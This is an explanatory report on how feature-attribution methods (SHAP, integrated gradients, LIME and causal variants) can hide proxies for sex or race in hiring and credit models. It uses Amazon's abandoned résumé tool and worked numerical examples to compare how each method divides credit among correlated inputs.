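# How Explanations of Automated Decisions Can Hide Proxies for Protected Traits: Counterfactual Stability of Attributions in Hiring and Credit

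## Attributions, proxies and the case of Amazon's hiring tool

Employers, banks and insurers use scoring models to decide whom to interview, whom to lend to and what price to charge. A scoring model is a program that takes facts about a person, such as the words on a résumé or the entries in a credit file, and returns a number. Engineers seldom write the scoring rule themselves. Instead, they run a training procedure that adjusts the model until its scores fit the outcomes of past cases, such as whom the firm hired or which borrowers repaid. The resulting rule can involve thousands of inputs in combinations that nobody chose, so engineers cannot tell why an applicant was rejected by looking at the code.

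*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites two American statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, which forbid lenders to disadvantage people by race, gender or ethnicity. A protected attribute is a trait like these that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for a decision. Even when a protected attribute is removed from a model's inputs, the model can still use a proxy, which is an input or combination of inputs that carries information about the attribute and can stand in for it. For example, American ZIP codes carry a good deal of information about race because of residential segregation, so a model can use ZIP code in place of race.

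Lenders know that ZIP codes can be proxies and can leave them out. Latent proxies are harder to deal with because nobody has labelled them as proxies. They can lie in a neutral-looking input, in a combination of inputs or inside the model. A merit feature is an input that the decision-maker is considered entitled to use, such as relevant skill. Even such an input can be a proxy if men and women tend to describe the same skill in different words.

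The usual tool for finding out what drove a particular score is an attribution, which lists a number for each of the model's inputs showing how much it contributed. If sex is not an input, it does not appear on the list, and if the model has picked up sex through other inputs, the attribution assigns its effect to those inputs. The reader may then see skills and university ranking on the list and no sign that sex affected the score.

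### What an attribution computes

Every attribution compares a case with a baseline, which may be a reference case or an average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that people who blame an outcome on a cause have in mind a situation without that cause. The baseline represents that situation. A black image can serve as the baseline in image recognition, but hiring and credit have no such obvious neutral applicant, and the choice of baseline affects the attribution. In a model that rewards income, an income of $60,000 gets a positive attribution if the baseline is $50,000 and a negative one if it is $70,000.

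The best-known attribution is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine revealing an applicant's inputs one at a time. With nothing revealed, the best guess at the score is the average over all applicants. Each new input moves the guess, and the last one brings it to the actual score. The size of a step depends on which inputs came earlier, so the method averages over every possible order:

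SHAP value of input *i* = average, over all orders, of [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is the set of inputs that come before *i* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score given only the inputs in *S*. One can fill in the inputs outside *S* either independently of those in *S* (marginal SHAP) or in line with their correlation to them (conditional SHAP). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which the facts on a résumé seldom are. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, an input's marginal SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

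Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed, instead measures how sensitive the score is to each input along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. An input's attribution is the score's average sensitivity to it along that line, multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value.

SHAP values and integrated gradients share a property called completeness:

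sum of all attributions = applicant's score − baseline score

If the applicant scores 40 and the baseline scores 55, completeness requires the attributions to add up to −15, but it leaves a lot of freedom in how to divide that total. Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example. The score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero on both, and the case has 1 on the first input and 3 on the second, so the score rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the case, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it the whole point. Another method changes the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. The score rises only at the second change, whichever input that is, so each input gets half a point. Both methods produce attributions that add up to 1, but only the averaging method gives the second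 input any credit, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME makes many altered copies of the case (for a text, by deleting words at random) and runs each one through the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For text, LIME keeps only a fixed number of words, so the explanation can omit a word that has a small effect on the score. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee completeness either.

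Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order of importance.

Integrated gradients always assign exactly zero to an input on which the model does not depend. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue, and it is one if the aim is a faithful explanation, meaning one that correctly shows what the model's output depends on. It also means that when a model uses sex only through other inputs, a faithful attribution of this kind assigns zero to sex.

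### Amazon's résumé models

Researchers studying these questions often cite a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from one Reuters story of October 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

The work began in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to around a dozen people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms in résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. The tool gave candidates between one and five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés containing the word "women's", as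 in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms. The informants told Dastin that the edits did not guarantee that the programs wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. One of them also said the models favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". It is unclear from the story whether this pattern existed before the edits or emerged after them.

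Besides being biased, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Their results looked almost random, and executives lost hope in the project.

Later accounts disagree about when Amazon disbanded the team. Dastin wrote in October 2018 that it had done so "by the start of last year", meaning the start of 2017. Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, a Fortune article of the same day, read him the same way, and Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* also gives early 2017. *Incident 37*, an entry in a public database of AI failures, gives 2015, the year Amazon noticed the bias. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give 2018, the year the story came out. The other two dates look like slips in retelling Dastin, so this report uses the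 start of 2017.

It is also unclear how much the tool affected real applicants. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's informants said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters looked at them.

### Would an explanation have hidden the bias?

In their survey of fairness in explanations, Popoola and Sheppard write that explanation methods, if applied to the tool's rejections, would have attributed them to "ostensibly neutral features (technical skills, university rankings)" and concealed the gender signal. They class this as a failure of counterfactual stability, which requires that the explanation a person receives would be about the same if their protected attribute had been different.

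This is a conjecture, because nobody has published an attribution for any of the 500 models. Dastin's story, which the survey cites for the case, contains none.

The conjecture looks doubtful for the original version of the tool. Its inputs were terms, so an attribution would list each term separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a model adds up weighted terms, and that "women's" has a weight of −1 star and appears in 5% of résumés. On a résumé with the word, its marginal SHAP value is −1 × (1 − 0.05) = −0.95, which would have alerted anyone who saw it that something was wrong. On a résumé without the word, the value is −1 × (0 − 0.05) = +0.05, a small bonus for not containing it.

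Word-level attributions pick out terms like these in practice. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, worked with 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms and trained a model to predict the applicant's gender. The model's SHAP values ranked "wellesley" (the name of a women's college), "actress" and "ballet" among the strongest signs of a female applicant. The model predicted gender and did not rank candidates, so it is only a parallel to Amazon's case.

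The detail about technical skills is also hard to reconcile with the original report. According to Dastin, the models learned to give hardly any weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as knowing particular programming languages. A faithful attribution would therefore have given those skills little credit. He does not mention university rankings.

The conjecture could still hold for the original tool if someone had condensed the explanation before showing it to recruiters, few of whom would read 50,000 lines. If the terms were added up under headings such as "skills", "education" and "activities", the totals would be correct, but they would hide the name of a women's college under "education" and the word "women's" under "activities".

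The conjecture is much more plausible after the repair. Once the tool treated "women's" and the two colleges as neutral, any remaining influence of sex had to come through terms that nobody had flagged. "Executed" is a latent proxy of this kind. A word-level attribution would faithfully list it as a reason for a high rating, and a recruiter would take it as a sign of someone who gets things done. To see the problem, the recruiter would need to know that men use the word more often, and no single applicant's attribution contains that fact.

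Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same sequence in a harmless setting. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheism group. Without the message headers, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead. The explanation exposed the problem because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, whereas "executed" on an engineer's résumé doesn't raise the same suspicion.

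Many other signals could also replace the ones removed. Parasurama and Sedoc matched men and women on experience, degree, field of study and skills, then removed names, gendered words and hobbies from their résumés. A language model could still tell the two groups apart with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the 100 most predictive remaining features lowered the score only to 0.81. These scores measure proxy capacity, which is how well a protected attribute can be recovered from an input, and a hiring model may not use everything it could recover. But they make it unlikely that neutralising a handful of terms would have been enough.

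Screening software has since moved away from term lists. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes current résumé screeners as using variants of BERT, a language model that represents each word in the context of the words around it. In these systems, the signal can come from phrasing rather than from a single word that an engineer could neutralise.

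The public record of Amazon's tool is not enough to answer three questions: where information about sex goes in a model once the obvious words no longer count, what the explanation shows when that information acts through inputs that also reflect merit, and whether a counterfactual test would detect it. The simplest such test is an attribute flip, which changes the recorded protected attribute and leaves every other input as it is. Parasurama and Sedoc note that Amazon's model did not explicitly include the candidate's gender, so there would have been nothing to flip. The score and explanation would have stayed the same, and the tool would have passed. In their paper on credit, Popoola and Sheppard object that even where the attribute is recorded, flipping race while holding the ZIP code fixed can produce a kind of person rarely or never seen in the real population. A more demanding test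 requires deciding what else on the résumé would have been different if the candidate had been a man.

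## How a model recovers a protected attribute it was never given

Amazon's models marked women down even though no input recorded an applicant's sex. An example small enough to work out by hand shows how a model can learn to do this from biased decisions.

### Deleting sex from a hiring model

A firm wants to score applicants automatically and trains a model on the ratings its recruiters gave in the past. Four quantities describe each past applicant:

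- *A* is sex: +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, with equal numbers of each.
- *S* is skill, on a scale with average 0 and variance 1. It is independent of *A*, so men and women are equally skilled.
- *U* is a score for the applicant's university, with *U* = 0.6*A* + *e*. The term *e* covers everything else that affects the score. It averages 0 and is unrelated to sex or skill. *U* also has variance 1, and it averages 0.6 for men and −0.6 for women.
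- *Y* is the recruiters' rating, with *Y* = *S* + *A*.

In other words, the recruiters judged skill correctly, then added a point for men and took one off for women. They ignored the university.

The firm fits its model by least squares, which picks the weights that minimize the average squared difference between score and rating. If sex is among the inputs, least squares finds the recruiters' rule exactly. The model is then *S* + *A*, the university gets no weight, and anyone who reads the formula can see the bias.

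Now suppose the firm deletes *A* and fits the model again on *S* and *U*. These two are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the weight on each is simply its covariance with the rating, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together:

weight on *S* = Cov(*S*, *S* + *A*) = Var(*S*) = 1

weight on *U* = Cov(0.6*A* + *e*, *S* + *A*) = 0.6 × Var(*A*) = 0.6

The new model is

*f* = *S* + 0.6*U*

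The university score had no effect of its own on the ratings, yet the model now gives a point of it more than half the weight of a point of skill. The firm removed sex from the inputs, but the ratings still depend on it, and 0.6*U* is the best approximation of *A* that a weighted sum of the remaining inputs can give. Adding 0.6*U* to a model that uses skill alone lowers its average squared error from 1 to 0.64.

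The new model is less biased than the recruiters, who scored men two points higher than equally skilled women. Under *f* the average gap is 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 points. But the model's bias also affects different people. A woman with a university score of 1 gains 0.6 points, while a man with a score of −1 loses 0.6, although the recruiters would have favoured him.

Insurance researchers call a price computed without the protected attribute an "unawareness price". *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) shows that such a price still involves an implicit inference about the attribute, because it equals the average of the prices each group would get, weighted by the probability that a customer with the same inputs belongs to each group.

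A model can recover a protected attribute it was never given only if the remaining inputs carry information about the attribute and the outcome still depends on the attribute once those inputs are known. If the recruiters had rated on skill alone, least squares would have returned *f* = *S*, however closely the university score tracked sex.

### Direct and induced discrimination

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives an example from lending. Some clerks lower the interest rate for applicants with high salaries and also for white applicants. The clerks don't use ZIP code, but it correlates with race. A model trained with race among its inputs reproduces the clerks' rule. Without race, the model gives ZIP code a weight proportional to its correlation with race. A lender that drops race because the law forbids using it therefore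 ends up with a version of redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

Grabowicz and colleagues distinguish direct discrimination from induced discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when changing only the protected attribute changes the decision in a way the law prohibits. The recruiters discriminated directly, since changing *A* from −1 to +1 moved their rating by two points. Induced discrimination occurs when another input associated with the protected attribute has a different influence than it would in a decision process free of discrimination. In the hiring example, that process is *Y* = *S*, where the university has no influence. The university's influence in *f* is 0.6, so *f* induces discrimination through the university score but does not discriminate directly.

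Their remedy is to train the model with the protected attribute instead of deleting it, then average the model's output over the values the attribute can take, in the proportions found in the population. For the hiring model this gives ½(*S* + 1) + ½(*S* − 1) = *S*, which is the fair rule. The "discrimination-free price" in the insurance literature has the same form. One drawback is that the firm has to collect data on sex and use it in training. The method also uses the other inputs as they are, so if past discrimination had depressed the salaries in the loan example, the lender would need to correct them first.

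Grabowicz and colleagues then tested how various training methods affect the influence of correlated inputs. They generated artificial data with two ordinary inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and a protected attribute *Z*, and raised the correlation between *X*₁ and *Z* in steps from 0 to 1. They measured each input's influence by the average size of its SHAP values.

In one dataset, all three variables affected the outcome. When the researchers dropped *Z* and trained the model as usual, the influence of *X*₁ grew with its correlation to *Z*, as the algebra predicts. The averaging method kept that influence close to its level in the model trained on all three variables.

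The more surprising result came from data without any discrimination, where only *X*₂ affected the outcome, though it correlated with the protected attribute *Z* at 0.5. The team tested "reductions", a family of fair-learning methods that look for the most accurate model satisfying a constraint, such as equal approval rates across groups. These methods relied more on *X*₁ as its correlation with *Z* rose, even though *X*₁ had no effect on the outcome. This let them use more of *X*₂ and still meet the constraint, presumably because *X*₁ could offset the difference between groups that *X*₂ introduced.

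Results on three standard datasets (criminal reoffending, German credit and American incomes) supported the same conclusion as those on artificial data. Most of the fair-learning methods produced smaller differences between groups than the averaging method did. However, they were significantly less accurate, and they either used the protected attribute directly or changed the influence of at least one of the two inputs most correlated with it. These results are harder to interpret because nobody knows what the real data would have looked like without discrimination. The experiments also used only simple logistic regressions.

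### Later work on biased training data

*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2023), a follow-up, instead evaluates a model trained on discriminatory decisions by its error on non-discriminatory ones. If discrimination simply adds or subtracts an amount for each group, as the recruiters' did, a version of the averaging method with better-chosen proportions provably minimises that error. This version also handles several protected attributes at once, such as race and sex.

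Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, carried the argument over to modern text models. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct. They then biased the scores on purpose, adding an average of *b* points for men and subtracting *b* for women. Their models read each application as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. Gender was not an input. For a model that predicts the biased scores as well as the embedding allows, they proved that

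bias of the model = bias when trained on correct scores + 2*b* × how far the embedding reveals gender

where bias means the average change in score when the same application looks male instead of female. To measure the last factor, they rewrote names, pronouns and other gendered cues in each application and recorded how far the predicted probability of a male applicant moved. It moved by 91 percentage points, so the models inherited nearly all of the bias. At *b* = 2.5, hardly any women remained in the top fifth of applicants.

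Removing the cues lowered a model's score for telling men from women only from 0.996 to 0.812, on the scale that Parasurama and Sedoc used for IT résumés. The lower score is very close to their 0.82.

Isley and colleagues also found that, even when trained on the correct scores, the model favoured female-looking applications by 0.67 points. Models with richer information about applicants showed almost no such bias, so the officers' scores were probably not the cause. More likely, the embeddings missed facts that matter for admission and correlate with gender, and the model used gendered cues in their place.

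They suggest that this could also explain Amazon's tool. The tool is usually said to have copied past discrimination in hiring, but a model that lacked job-relevant information correlated with gender could penalise the word "women's" even if the hiring data were unbiased. No published evidence settles which explanation is right. The finding also exposes a weakness in averaging out the protected attribute. In the admissions data, that method corrected for the 0.67 points as if they were unfair, and so admitted fewer women than a model built on criteria the admissions staff had chosen.

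Isley and colleagues added bias artificially, but proxy effects also occur in the kinds of systems courts use. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie studied models for deciding which defendants in New York City to detain before trial. Nearly all the commonly used models had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants.

### Capacity and use

An input can have proxy capacity without being used as a proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, counts an input as used only if it helps to produce the model's output. In the hiring example, if *e* follows a bell curve, guessing "man" whenever the university score is above zero is right 77% of the time. The guess would be just as accurate if the recruiters had been fair, but the model would then give the university no weight, so its proxy capacity would go unused.

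*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model could probably predict skin colour from a collection of face images, but this doesn't mean that every face recognition system built on those images uses skin colour to discriminate.

An input's capacity to predict a protected attribute is a weak basis on its own for an accusation of proxy discrimination, because almost any two interesting facts about people correlate a little. That capacity also varies with the population. Tschantz imagines an input that is unrelated to the protected attribute worldwide, strongly related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. An auditor could therefore reach either verdict depending on which population they chose to test.

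A feature can have a weak overall association with a protected attribute even when some of its values identify that attribute almost perfectly. Weerts and colleagues examined census data on 48,842 Americans, in which one column gives each person's relationship to the householder. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (interchangeable), the column's association with sex was only 0.271. Yet all but one of the 19,716 people listed as "husband" were male, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as "wife" were female. The overall figure was low because categories such as "not in family" contain many people of both sexes.

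Whether a model "uses" an input depends on whether the other inputs are allowed to change with it. One test is to change the input, hold the others fixed and see whether the score moves, but this ignores any effect the input has on the others. Weerts and colleagues describe a model for hiring programmers that gives a high weight to years of experience and almost none to the subject of the applicant's degree. Changing the degree alone hardly affects the score. But if studying computer science leads people to start programming earlier, a different degree would have meant different experience and therefore a different score.

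### Proxies made of several inputs

So far the proxy has been one input, which a careful engineer could find and delete. Weerts and colleagues call this a simple proxy. In a complex proxy, the information lies in a combination of inputs. Their example is a boys' school that began admitting girls in a particular year. The school now has many female graduates, so attendance alone doesn't reveal an applicant's sex, and neither does age, but the two together identify the older graduates as men.

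Tschantz gives a more extreme case, in which neither input alone carries any information about sex. Suppose two yes-or-no answers always agree for men and always disagree for women, and half of each sex answers yes to each question. An auditor who checks one question at a time will find nothing, although the pair reveals every applicant's sex. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree or a neural network, could exploit this pattern, but a model that only adds up weighted inputs could not.

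Even a weighted sum can combine weak proxies into a strong one. Suppose fourteen inputs replace the university score. Each has a correlation of 0.2 with sex, and they are related to one another only through sex. Each explains 4% of the variation in *A*, little enough for a reviewer to let it pass. Together they explain about 37%, slightly more than the university score's 36%.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, expect a ban on obvious proxies to achieve little. If the protected attribute helps predict the outcome and nothing more direct is available, training will find less intuitive proxies.

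### When the proxy is also relevant to the job

The university score was an easy case because it had nothing to do with the ratings, which is seldom true of real inputs. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who point out that criteria relevant to a sound decision are sometimes also reliable proxies for a protected group, and that removing them makes the decisions less accurate.

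Different rating habits turn the same university score into an idle input, a pure proxy, a merit feature or a mixture:

| Recruiters' past rule | Model trained with sex | Model trained without sex |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | *S* | *S* |
| *S* + *A* | *S* + *A* | *S* + 0.6*U* |
| *S* + 0.6*U* | *S* + 0.6*U* | *S* + 0.6*U* |
| *S* + 0.5*U* + *A* | *S* + 0.5*U* + *A* | *S* + 1.1*U* |

The model is *S* + 0.6*U* whether it learned from recruiters who penalised women or from recruiters who simply valued universities. Neither the formula nor an attribution computed from it shows which history produced the model. Under the mixed rule, the university score's weight of 1.1 combines 0.5 for the university itself with 0.6 for what it reveals about sex, so deleting the score would remove both.

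Whether using such an input counts as discrimination depends on the definition. The broadest definition treats any input that correlates with a protected attribute as a proxy, so the university score would count as one in every row where it has a weight. Tschantz objects that this is too broad. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it seems odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using a proxy for race.

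Prince and Schwarcz count the use of an input as proxy discrimination only if the input's usefulness comes at least partly from its link to the protected attribute. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the model included each person's genetic data, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It would predict claims just as well after the model took race into account, so on this definition it is not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more. In the table, the model that came from *S* + *A* therefore counts as proxy discrimination, while the identical model that came from *S* + 0.6*U* does not. The mixed case, where part of the university score's usefulness comes from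 sex, also counts.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) measures proxy discrimination by how much an input's weight shifts when the protected attribute is added back to the model. The approach comes from *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011). In the mixed case, the shift is 0.6, which leaves a weight of 0.5 that the firm could defend.

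That split is the most useful answer for a firm that wants to keep a relevant input, but it has limits. Tschantz points out that some training methods divide weight evenly between two equally good predictors, so each will look like a proxy for the other. A more serious problem is that the 0.5 reflects what the recruiters rewarded, which may not be what the job requires. If they overrated famous universities for men and women alike, that error would be counted as merit. Even after the correction, the average man would score 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 points above the average woman.

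Grabowicz and colleagues leave it to courts and legislators to decide whether that remaining gap is lawful, as it sometimes is. At Berkeley in the 1970s, women had a lower admission rate than men largely because they applied to more selective departments, and the process as a whole was considered lawful. Weerts and colleagues explain that European law uses a different test. If a criterion is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex, and significantly worsens someone's treatment, the employer generally cannot justify it. Looser statistical links fall under indirect discrimination, which an employer can defend by showing a legitimate and proportionate aim. A university score with many women at the top would presumably be treated as indirect discrimination.

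*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that no formal property makes a variable a proxy for race. American courts have applied the label to ancestry and geography but declined to apply it to hairstyles closely associated with Black people, and the article regards these as political and moral choices. It also questions the idea of subtracting the effect of race from other inputs, because officials have historically used facts such as ancestry and birthplace to decide a person's race.

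## How attribution methods share credit among correlated features

The firm now scores new applicants with *f* = *S* + 0.6*U*, the model it trained without sex as an input. One applicant is a woman with a skill of 0.5 and a university score of −0.6, which is the average for women. Her score is 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.14, while the average applicant scores 0. She asks the firm what her score was based on.

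### One applicant's explanation

Both inputs average 0, so her marginal SHAP values are

skill: 1 × (0.5 − 0) = +0.5

university: 0.6 × (−0.6 − 0) = −0.36

Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give the same numbers, because the score's sensitivity to each input is constant along the line from the baseline to the applicant. The two attributions add up to 0.14, as completeness requires. Sex is not on the list, and if the firm added it, its marginal SHAP value would be zero because the formula does not contain it.

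This explanation is faithful to the model. Her university score lowered her result by 0.36 points, and with an average university score she would have scored 0.5. But the explanation does not show that the university score has a weight only because the recruiters favoured men.

The baseline affects how much the explanation shows her. If the firm compares her with the average man, whose university score is 0.6, the university's attribution grows to −0.72. If it compares her with the average woman, the attribution is zero and the university drops out of the explanation.

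An auditor who knows every applicant's sex can learn more from marginal SHAP by averaging the attributions within each group. The university score's average attribution is −0.36 for women and +0.36 for men, while skill's is zero for both. The difference of 0.72 equals the whole gap between the model's average scores for men and women, so the gap arises through the university score. For any model, completeness guarantees that the gaps in average attributions add up to the gap in average scores. These averages don't show whether the weight on the university score is justified.

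### Adding sex to the list

SHAP needs only an expected score for each set of known facts. An auditor can therefore include sex among those facts even though the model never reads it. Conditional SHAP fills in whatever is still unknown in line with its correlation to what is known. Skill is unrelated to the other two facts and gets +0.5 in every order. For sex and university, the order matters:

- If sex comes first, learning that the applicant is a woman lowers her expected university score from 0 to −0.6 and her expected score by 0.36. Her actual university score is also −0.6, so revealing it changes nothing.
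- If the university score comes first, it lowers the expected score by 0.36. Revealing her sex then changes nothing, because the model does not use it.

Averaging the two orders gives sex and the university −0.18 each, so an input the model never reads gets as much credit as one it reads.

The same calculation for any applicant gives 0.18*A* for sex and 0.6*U* − 0.18*A* for the university. Every woman therefore gets −0.18 for sex, whatever her university. A woman with a university score of 1 gains 0.6 points from the model, which conditional SHAP splits into −0.18 for sex and +0.78 for the university. The −0.18 is half the difference between women's average model score and the overall average, which an auditor could calculate without an attribution method.

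Sex must be added explicitly. Conditional SHAP applied only to skill and university again gives +0.5 and −0.36, because the two are uncorrelated.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed the same effect in health data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal SHAP value was zero. When they included it among the features to be explained and computed conditional SHAP values, it received credit and the other features received less. They suggest using this to detect a model's dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, though they note that a plain correlation analysis can also find the features that stand in for it.

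### The model or the data

Researchers disagree about whether an unused input should receive credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that it should not. In their example, two yes-or-no inputs always agree, and the model returns the first one. Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the second, which the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues distinguish facts about a person from the values entered into a program. To find out what an entry does, one changes it and leaves the others alone, even if the corresponding facts are correlated. Averaging over the other entries then gives marginal SHAP.

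The paper also reports experiments on linear models, in which marginal SHAP had smaller errors than conditional SHAP. This result adds little to the argument, because error was measured against each feature's weight times its difference from the average. That is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, so conditional SHAP could not have had smaller errors.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of inputs that real people never have, where training does not constrain its behaviour. They took a network that predicted income and retrained it to reduce its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for nearly everyone in the data, yet marginal SHAP gave sex no credit in the retrained one. Conditional SHAP explained both networks similarly. *Manifold Restricted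 Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also warns that a developer can exploit a model's behaviour outside the real data to hide its reliance on a trait such as race.

Chen and colleagues think that marginal and conditional SHAP suit different purposes. They trained a model of loan default and used each method to rank every applicant's features by their attributions. They then replaced as many as ten features with their average values, one at a time, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because conditional SHAP had given credit to features that the model hardly used. Marginal SHAP is therefore more useful to an applicant who wants to change the model's output.

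Their other experiment used data on 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated drug response. The model used only a few genes from groups that vary together. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 because it also credited informative genes that the model had not used. This is useful to a biologist who wants to learn about the genes rather than the model.

Both methods are useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, since marginal SHAP identifies the inputs that moved the score and conditional SHAP identifies the facts about a person that predict it. Conditional SHAP can give credit to sex, but that does not prove discrimination. The model *S* + 0.6*U* could also have come from recruiters who valued universities and ignored sex, and sex would still get −0.18. Even with a model that used only skill, sex would get some credit if the men and women who applied differed in average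 skill.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns against substituting one version for the other. It points to DEDACT, a method that breaks down the conditional importance of a fact by the inputs through which that fact enters the model. In the hiring example, this breakdown would trace the information about sex to the university score, which is what an auditor needs to know.

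Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute because it requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is difficult to get when there are many inputs. For the gene data, one step of the calculation took Chen and colleagues six hours on a laptop.

### Putting causes before effects

Sex can affect which university a person attends, but not the reverse. Neither version of SHAP uses this fact. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses it by averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the hiring example, sex must then come before the university score, so sex gets −0.36 and the university score gets zero.

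The case for crediting one input over another is clearest when the second merely copies the first. In *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, Gao and Zhao (2024) compare an online video with an unauthorised copy. The two carry identical information, but the credit for the content belongs to whoever made the original.

Frye, Rowat and Feige tried their method on a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Their causal order placed age, sex, race and native country before the other inputs, which included marital status, education and occupation. Sex had a fairly small value under conditional SHAP but the largest of all under the causal order, because it predicts much about the later inputs. That ranking doesn't measure discrimination, since the value for sex includes every route from sex to income, such as hours worked per week.

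Their method can also reverse the order to leave out routes of influence that the auditor considers fair. A "resolving variable" may depend on a protected attribute but can still legitimately influence the decision. The auditor reveals the resolving variables first, then sees what the protected attribute adds.

Frye and colleagues tested this on two artificial sets of college admissions data. In both, women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the unfair set, two-thirds of men but only a third of women also received an unrecorded referral. The admission rates were similar in the two sets, at 62% for men and 38% for women in the fair one and 64% and 36% in the unfair one. With department as the resolving variable, gender's attribution was close to zero in the fair set and clearly above zero in the unfair one.

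The network in that test took gender as an input, so gender could still receive credit after department was accounted for. The hiring model does not take sex as an input. If the auditor treats the university score as a resolving variable, sex receives zero credit. This clears the model by assumption, because sex would receive zero credit even if the recruiters had been twice as biased.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the orders of revealing the inputs but changes how the method fills in unknown ones. Revealing an input means setting it by intervention, which changes its effects but not its causes. If sex affects the university score, each gets −0.18 in the hiring model, as with conditional SHAP. If the two are correlated only because they share a cause, setting sex does not change the university score, so sex gets zero.

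Race and a feature correlated with it could plausibly share a cause, though such a cause is hard to imagine for sex. For example, a person's race and childhood neighbourhood both come from their parents. To the extent that this explains the correlation, causal Shapley values give race no credit for a model's use of neighbourhood.

The woman's score of 0.14 therefore has several possible explanations:

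| Method | Skill | University | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, or integrated gradients from zero | +0.5 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP with sex added | +0.5 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Causal Shapley values, sex affects university | +0.5 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Causal Shapley values, shared cause only | +0.5 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, sex first | +0.5 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Asymmetric, university first | +0.5 | −0.36 | 0 |

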